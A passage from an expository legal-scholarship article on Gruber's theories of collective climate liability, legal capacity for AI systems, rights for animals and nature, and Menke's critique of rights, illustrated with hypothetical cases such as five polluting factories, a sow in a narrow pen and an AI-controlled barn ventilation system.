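The 2013 rule on robots would not help an investor who sold at the bottom of a sudden market fall, because it excludes purely financial loss. This exclusion makes sense because what one investor loses in such a fall, another often gains by buying cheaply. Auer notes that the gaps in tort law are deliberate where a loss merely redistributes wealth. Rules that let an exchange pause trading or cancel obviously mistaken trades are likely to help more than creating a new legal subject that can be held liable.

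### The cupola

Climate damage is even harder to attribute to individuals, because every flood or drought that warming worsens has millions of contributors. Gruber wrote about it in *Die Cupola im Anthropozän* (2023), published in English as *The Anthropocenic Cupola* (2024).

The *cupola*, Italian for "dome", is a common name for the top of the Mafia's hierarchy. In Gruber's account, Italian criminal law uses the idea to treat Mafia members as accomplices in the organisation's crimes, so that prosecutors need not trace every crime to every member. Teubner applied the idea to environmental liability in 1994. Courts and lawmakers had already made causation easier to prove in pollution cases, for instance by reversing the burden of proof or extending joint liability. Teubner argued that these devices concealed a more basic change, because polluters were now paying for what others had done.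 This cupola is "invisible" because the polluters, unlike companies in a corporate group, need not be linked by any organisation or contracts.

Suppose five factories discharge the same solvent into a lake, the waterworks has to buy a million-euro filter, and no chemist can determine whose solvent made it necessary. Under *pollution share liability*, a factory responsible for 30 per cent of the discharge pays 300,000 euros. Under *market share liability*, each factory pays according to its share of the market for its product. Teubner also considered grouping the companies in a supply chain, or creating a common fund like the American Superfund for contaminated sites.

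Teubner would group polluters according to whether they could manage the risk together. The five factories could inspect one another's drains, and market share liability would give them a reason to, because each would pay for part of the damage when a neighbour's pipe leaks. He admits that individual responsibility suffers, and asks whether the gain in joint prevention outweighs that loss.

Gruber wants to apply this to product markets, supply chains and ecological problem areas such as polluted rivers. He considers pollution shares particularly relevant to the climate. Yet a company that pays only for its own emissions has little reason to watch its competitors, which makes the argument from joint prevention much weaker. A lake with five factories also fits Teubner's test far better than an atmosphere that everyone uses. Gruber suggests that Shell and its competitors could monitor each other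 and penalise free riders, but competition authorities would probably question such coordination between oil companies.

Gruber finds support in two Dutch cases. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order for the state to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 25 per cent from 1990 levels by 2020. In 2021 a court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut emissions by 45 per cent from 2019 levels by 2030, though Shell only had to make its best efforts on emissions from suppliers and customers. Gruber reads the Shell judgment as collective attribution, because the court looked at the company's control and influence and stressed that other oil and gas companies were responsible too.

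But the court's order applied only to Shell and did not make it pay for anyone else's emissions. In November 2024 the appeal court set the order aside. It accepted that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions but did not think it could impose a particular percentage reduction. Gruber notes that neither case involved compensation, and that no legal system has yet created the separate entity that would represent a group of polluters as a defendant.

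The tort scholar Gerhard Wagner objects that climate policy belongs to parliaments and governments. He argues that a civil trial between two parties is badly suited to a conflict that involves everyone, and that if one country's courts burden its companies, foreign competitors may take over the business and the emissions. Gruber replies that civil courts would only help to enforce climate policies that politicians have already adopted, and that the crisis is too urgent for any part of society to wait. His point about enforcement is reasonable where the policy is specific enough for courts to apply. Gruber's appeal to urgency does not address the problem of foreign competitors, because a measure that only moves emissions abroad is no more useful in an emergency.

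Other scholars argue for extensive liability without the cupola. Lieberknecht (2026), in *Anteilige Haftung im Rahmen deliktischer und negatorischer Ansprüche*, reports a near-consensus that an emitter would owe at most its proportional share of climate damage. An emitter responsible for half a per cent of emissions would then owe at most 5,000 euros for damage of a million euros. Lieberknecht argues that existing German tort law, rigorously applied, makes such an emitter liable for the entire damage. If that is right, a claimant does not need a new collective defendant, although it seems harsh to demand the whole million from a company that contributed so little.

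Ellis (2024), in *Forms of Law for the Anthropocene*, proposes developing negligence law through companies' due diligence obligations, which would require firms to find out more about the environmental consequences of their business. The defendant would still be an individual company, and courts would ask what it should have known, a question they are used to answering.

### Nonhuman subjects of attribution

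In 2025 Gruber and Jann Maatz published "Nichtmenschliche Zurechnungssubjekte" ("Nonhuman subjects of attribution"), an article on moving private-law responsibility away from the human individual. Its title puts nonhumans at the center. In the 2013 article, nonhumans acted alongside people, but the manufacturer and the operator were liable, and the robot's legal personhood was an afterthought. This is a change of emphasis, since the idea of nonhuman subjects goes back to Gruber's work on software agents.

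Maatz calls the wider programme "deanthropocentric", but the proposal is less radical than the word suggests. In a single-authored English article, Maatz (2025) explains that nonhumans would gain no inherent right to have rights. They would have something close to Gruber's partial legal capacity. Maatz also wants to treat some devices and data as parts of a person, so that an attack on them can count as an attack on the person. This resembles Gruber's extended legal subject, but its purpose is to protect people rather than make them liable.

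Section 823 of the Civil Code requires "whoever" unlawfully injures another to pay compensation. Maatz thinks "whoever" could include an AI system. A court would check whether the system had violated one of a set of rules of conduct. If it had, its operator or owner would pay, much as an employer is liable for harm caused by an employee.

This would help the patient with the missed tumour less than Gruber's 2013 rule would. She would still have to show that the program fell below the required standard, and a program that performs better than radiologists may have met it. But the hospital would have no reason to switch off a safer tool, since it would not have to pay for misses that broke no rule.

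Auer's objection is stronger against this construction than against joint liability. Finding that a program broke the law cannot deter it from causing harm, and a human or a company pays the damages in any case. Lawmakers could instead make operators liable for their AI systems as employers are for staff. Maatz's version might still help a court that has no such statute and wants to reach the same result under the existing Code, but the judge would first have to accept that "whoever" includes a machine.

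## Rights for animals, nature and people without protection

Gruber wrote about people's duties to nonhumans before he turned to the duties nonhumans might have to people. His doctoral thesis, *Rechtsschutz für nichtmenschliches Leben* ("Legal protection for nonhuman life", 2006), deals with the moral status of living things and how to build it into animal protection, nature conservation and environmental law. His 2007 article "Die Rechte des Lebendigen" ("The rights of the living") also covers whole communities of life, such as habitats.

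German law already protects animals to some extent. The Animal Welfare Act forbids causing an animal pain, suffering or harm without reasonable cause, and since 2002 the constitution has obliged the state to protect animals. Under the Civil Code, animals are not things, but the rules on things apply to them unless a special rule provides otherwise.

Animals, however, have no claims of their own. If a farmer keeps a sow in an illegally narrow pen and the veterinary office does nothing, the sow has no right that anyone could enforce for her. In some German states an animal welfare association can sue, but elsewhere the matter may well end with the office. When environmental groups sued in the name of the North Sea seals in 1988, a Hamburg court dismissed the action because seals cannot be parties to a lawsuit. The legal scholar Saskia Stucki, who has explored a rights-based alternative to animal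 protection law, specifically mentions Gruber's thesis and Jörg Leimbacher's book on the rights of nature.

In a later essay, Gruber names the specific vulnerability of living beings as a basis for rights. This suits a sow, which can suffer, but is harder to apply to a bog, which people can drain but cannot make suffer. If "vulnerable" only means that something can get worse, the word covers a bog but also a car. Gruber could answer that a bog, unlike a car, maintains itself, because its mosses hold the water they need.

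But the bog's claims may conflict with those of the animals in and around it. When deer eat every young tree in a forest, a forester can protect the forest by shooting some of the deer. Both the deer and the forest have a claim because they are vulnerable, but a court cannot decide from vulnerability alone which claim to prefer.

### Computers and genes as parts of a person

In his habilitation book, *Bioinformationsrecht* (2015) ("Bio-information law"), Gruber starts with people. He argues that their information technology is part of their physical and mental make-up, as are body parts, genetic information and brain scans. Clinics, laboratories and companies can separate these from the person and pass them on. Gruber calls the rules on who has which rights in them bio-information law.

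Suppose a computer game installs a program that searches the player's hard disk for cheating software and reports to the publisher. Property law is of little help because the program damages nothing, and data protection law covers only personal data. In 2008 the Federal Constitutional Court recognised a basic right to the confidentiality and integrity of information technology systems, in a case about secret searches by the state. Gruber examines how consumer, contract and tort law could protect people's systems in a similar way. The player could then object to the search itself, whatever the program found.

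Here the computer counts as part of the person whom the law protects, as in Maatz's later proposal for devices and data, and has no rights of its own. German courts have moved a little in this direction. In 2013 the Federal Court of Justice held that a customer who loses his internet connection can claim compensation for the loss of use without proving a financial loss. Gruber later wrote a commentary on the ruling.

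The idea works less well for genes. Sisters share many of their genes, so one who publishes her genome also reveals much about the other. If genetic information is part of a person, much of it is part of both sisters, and the one who wants to publish has as good a claim as the one who does not.

### "Why Non-Human Rights?"

Gruber's short essay *Warum Nicht-Menschenrechte?* (2016), published in English in 2020 as "Why Non-Human Rights?", begins with the refugees who were then fleeing to Europe in large numbers across the Mediterranean and through the Balkans. In principle they all had human rights. Gruber objects that in practice these rights worked as citizens' rights, which helped nationals and at best refugees who had already arrived, but meant practically nothing for someone still at sea.

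He takes this diagnosis from the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who had been stateless herself after fleeing Nazi Germany. Citizens whose government mistreats them still belong to a political community whose laws they can invoke, but stateless people have lost that membership. Arendt wrote that they are set apart by the fact that nobody even wants to oppress them. She concluded that there is only one human right, the right to have rights.

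Gruber thinks that even this right has no firmer foundation than the others, because it depends on people attributing it to someone, and they do not attribute it to everyone. But if rights exist only where people grant them, Europe is not violating any right of the refugee at sea, and it is unclear what Gruber is objecting to. He needs a claim that exists before the law recognises it, and he finds it in claims outside or prior to law that are rooted in "natural" life.

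Gruber next questions the idea of the *natural person*, the lawyers' term for a human being as a holder of rights. Under the Prussian code of 1794, a human being was still a person only insofar as he enjoyed certain rights in civil society. Today's Civil Code gives everyone legal capacity at birth. A legislature had to write that rule too, though it now seems self-evident. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen concluded that even physical persons exist in law only as legal constructions, and Gruber agrees. As in his work on software agents, Gruber defines a person by function, as a bearer of acts and rights who need not be human.

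Gruber calls the natural person an illusion or "at best" a fiction. This is a good answer to anyone who says that only humans can by nature be legal subjects, but it fits the case of refugees poorly, because they are in trouble precisely when their status depends on what others attribute to them. The rule that everyone who is born is a person gives them some protection, since no official has to decide whether they qualify. Gruber's view makes it easier to extend this status to others, but also easier to take it away.

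For people whom the law ignores, Gruber proposes protecting both individuals and the social institutions that make individual freedom possible. He leaves this abstract, but it might mean that a rescue organisation could sue to keep its ship at sea because people there depend on rescue, without first finding an individual whose rights were violated.

Animals, habitats and future generations cannot fight for recognition. Following Latour, Gruber calls them *quasi-subjects*, which connect nature with society and are neither purely natural individuals nor mere products of society or language. He denies that rights have to rest on reciprocity, in which each side recognises the other. In his view, they could also come from one-sided care, with vulnerability as their basis instead of the mutual recognition that exists among autonomous adults.

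The legal status of newborns supports Gruber's view here. A newborn can inherit a house and sue through her parents, even though she recognises nobody's rights and owes nobody anything. A critic may reply that she will learn to reciprocate, but some children never do, and they have the same rights.

Gruber's ethics of care explains why people should consider animals' interests, but not why animals should have a right to this. A farmer may look after his sow very well and still send her to slaughter. A right would matter most where the interests of the carer and the animal diverge, so somebody other than the carer must be able to invoke it.

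### Menke's reply

The philosopher Christoph Menke raised this problem in the same issue of the journal. In *Warum Rechte?* ("Why rights?", 2016), he places Gruber in a long tradition of inventing new rights. The French philosopher Jacques Derrida had said that the left should do this, and Menke thinks modern emancipation has always worked this way, beginning with the middle classes, who invented natural rights to fight the feudal order.

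Workers and women later found that the law did not regard them as independent or, in Kant's phrase, as their own masters. Excluding them was consistent with the law's own standards, so they could not simply demand that courts apply it properly. They needed a new idea of the subject. Once people understood the subject as a product of social conditions, for instance, they could demand social rights. Rights for animals and artefacts appear to be the next step.

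Menke sees a break here. In the earlier struggles, people had rights because they had fought for them, and whoever fights for his own rights implicitly demands rights for everyone. The holder of rights was therefore also a political subject, whereas a sow can only receive rights. Menke credits Gruber, who speaks of one-sided care, with accepting this openly, but he adds a consequence that Gruber does not draw. If one side only grants rights and the other only receives them, granting them is a way of ruling, and it presupposes a sovereign state that creates and maintains the status.

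Menke opposes returning to the older idea of rights because he thinks it never achieved its aim. People fight for rights so that they can take part in society as equals. But a right, once won, protects whatever its holder happens to want and puts it beyond political challenge. For instance, citizens may fight together for freedom of contract against feudal privilege, and a factory owner may later use the same freedom to resist limits on working hours.

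Deitert and Wieland's review of Menke's book *Kritik der Rechte* describes the history behind this argument. In Menke's account, Athenian law taught people to be virtuous, Roman law commanded what was reasonable, and modern law permits what people naturally strive for. In the English version, *Why Rights?* (2020), Menke concludes that people should question the form of rights itself instead of extending rights to more and more holders.

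Menke also argues on Gruber's own terms. The Frankfurt theorists Gruber draws on, including Wiethölter and Teubner, want law to secure equal participation in social life. Menke grants that animals, machines and even materials play some part in social practices, and that they can matter for more than their usefulness. He doubts that they can be the equals of participants who can think about their part and govern themselves. In his view, a law that aims at equality should organise equal participation directly. The one legitimate function of rights would then be to let people stay out of it. He calls this "a law without rights", but in the reply he does not describe its institutions.

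Much of Gruber's essay survives this criticism. Menke does not dispute that the natural person is a legal construction or that lawmakers could give an animal a claim. His objection applies to the step from care to rights, and it also undermines the parallel between refugees and habitats. Unlike habitats, refugees can demand rights, and they do so by organising, protesting and suing. Their difficulty is that others do not listen. If the law treats both refugees and habitats as objects of care, it leaves refugees dependent on other people's goodwill, a dependence that a right to have rights was supposed to end.

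Menke's point about domination is less convincing for farm animals. People already decide when a sow eats, breeds and dies. A right that a court enforces against the farmer would limit this power, even if the state grants that right.

Newborns are a problem for Menke too, since they have never fought for anything. He could reply that adults fought on everyone's behalf, but people can also fight on behalf of nature. More than 600,000 people signed the petition for the Spanish law that made the Mar Menor a legal person, and anyone may now go to court in the lagoon's name. It is odd to call that result depoliticised, even though others campaigned on the lagoon's behalf.

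The one function of rights that Menke considers legitimate, protection from society, also suits wild animals fairly well, because a seal mostly needs people to leave it alone. He is presumably thinking of people who could take part in society and prefer not to. But he gives no reason why this protection should depend on the ability to take part.

Gruber's publication list includes no direct reply to Menke. The most likely place for one is *Gegenrechte* ("Counter-rights"), a volume that Fischer-Lescano, Franzki and Horst (2018) edited after a February 2017 conference on the critique of individual rights. Menke wrote the opening chapter. Gruber's chapter, "Fluide Zivilverfahren" ("Fluid civil proceedings"), is about presenting "enabling rights" and counter-rights in court, but it is unclear whether he responds to Menke there. The idea of fluid proceedings, at least, was not a response, because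 Gruber had already used it in his 2015 book.

Court procedure could help by letting several people speak for a bog and dispute each other's accounts of what it needs. The state would then not define the bog's interests alone, though the bog still could not choose its representatives.

### Duties for machines and protection for animals

Gruber would give machines legal status because of what they do, and animals because of what can happen to them. Suppose an AI system that controls the ventilation in a pig barn switches off the fans on a hot night to save electricity, and the pigs suffer heatstroke. On Gruber's reasoning, the system would qualify for legal status because it operates the fans, and the pigs would qualify because they can be harmed.

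If the system were a partial legal subject with its own assets, it would owe compensation because the law would attribute the shutdown to it. Today that compensation would go to the farmer. German law lets owners recover treatment costs well above an animal's value, but the farmer may decide not to have the pigs treated. If the pigs were partial legal subjects too, a representative could claim the cost of treatment on their behalf and insist that the money go toward veterinary care.

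These positions are consistent because the system owes something on account of its function, while the pigs have a claim because they are vulnerable. German law already separates the ability to hold rights from the ability to act, so a six-year-old, for example, can own a house but cannot sell it.

But the case for pigs has little to do with the case for machines. Someone can support rights for pigs and reject legal status for ventilation systems, or the reverse. The argument that a person is only a function removes an obstacle to both proposals but is not a reason to adopt either.

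Function also cannot explain why Gruber reserves full legal status, for the foreseeable future, for living beings. A limited company is not alive, but it is a full legal person. By "full" he must mean something more, presumably the dignity and basic rights he denies to software agents. But a bog could never meet the conditions he set for the dignity of artificial beings, such as striving for recognition. If vulnerability is enough for animals and habitats, Gruber should ask whether a machine can be harmed in a way that matters for its own sake. He might still conclude that it can't, but he would need a different argument from the one about recognition.

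Gruber ends the essay by calling for "human dignity as the dignity of the living". In German constitutional law, human dignity is inviolable, and courts do not weigh it against other interests. If every living thing had dignity in this sense, people could not kill animals or plants for food. Gruber would need a weaker version, like Switzerland's. The Swiss constitution protects the dignity of living beings, but the law allows people to impose strain on an animal if overriding interests justify it.

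Schmitz-Lämmle's *Individualtierschutz in Recht und Grundgesetz* (2022), a Bremen dissertation for which Gruber was the second examiner, distinguishes dignity from legal capacity. On this view, only human beings have dignity under the German constitution, but giving animals a graded legal capacity would not violate it. Schmitz-Lämmle discusses a "hybrid" partial capacity, in which animals would take part in law through associations with people, and examines whether people could still own them. This approach gives up the dignity of the living, but a sow in a narrow pen would probably gain more from an enforceable claim to a wider pen than from recognition of her dignity.
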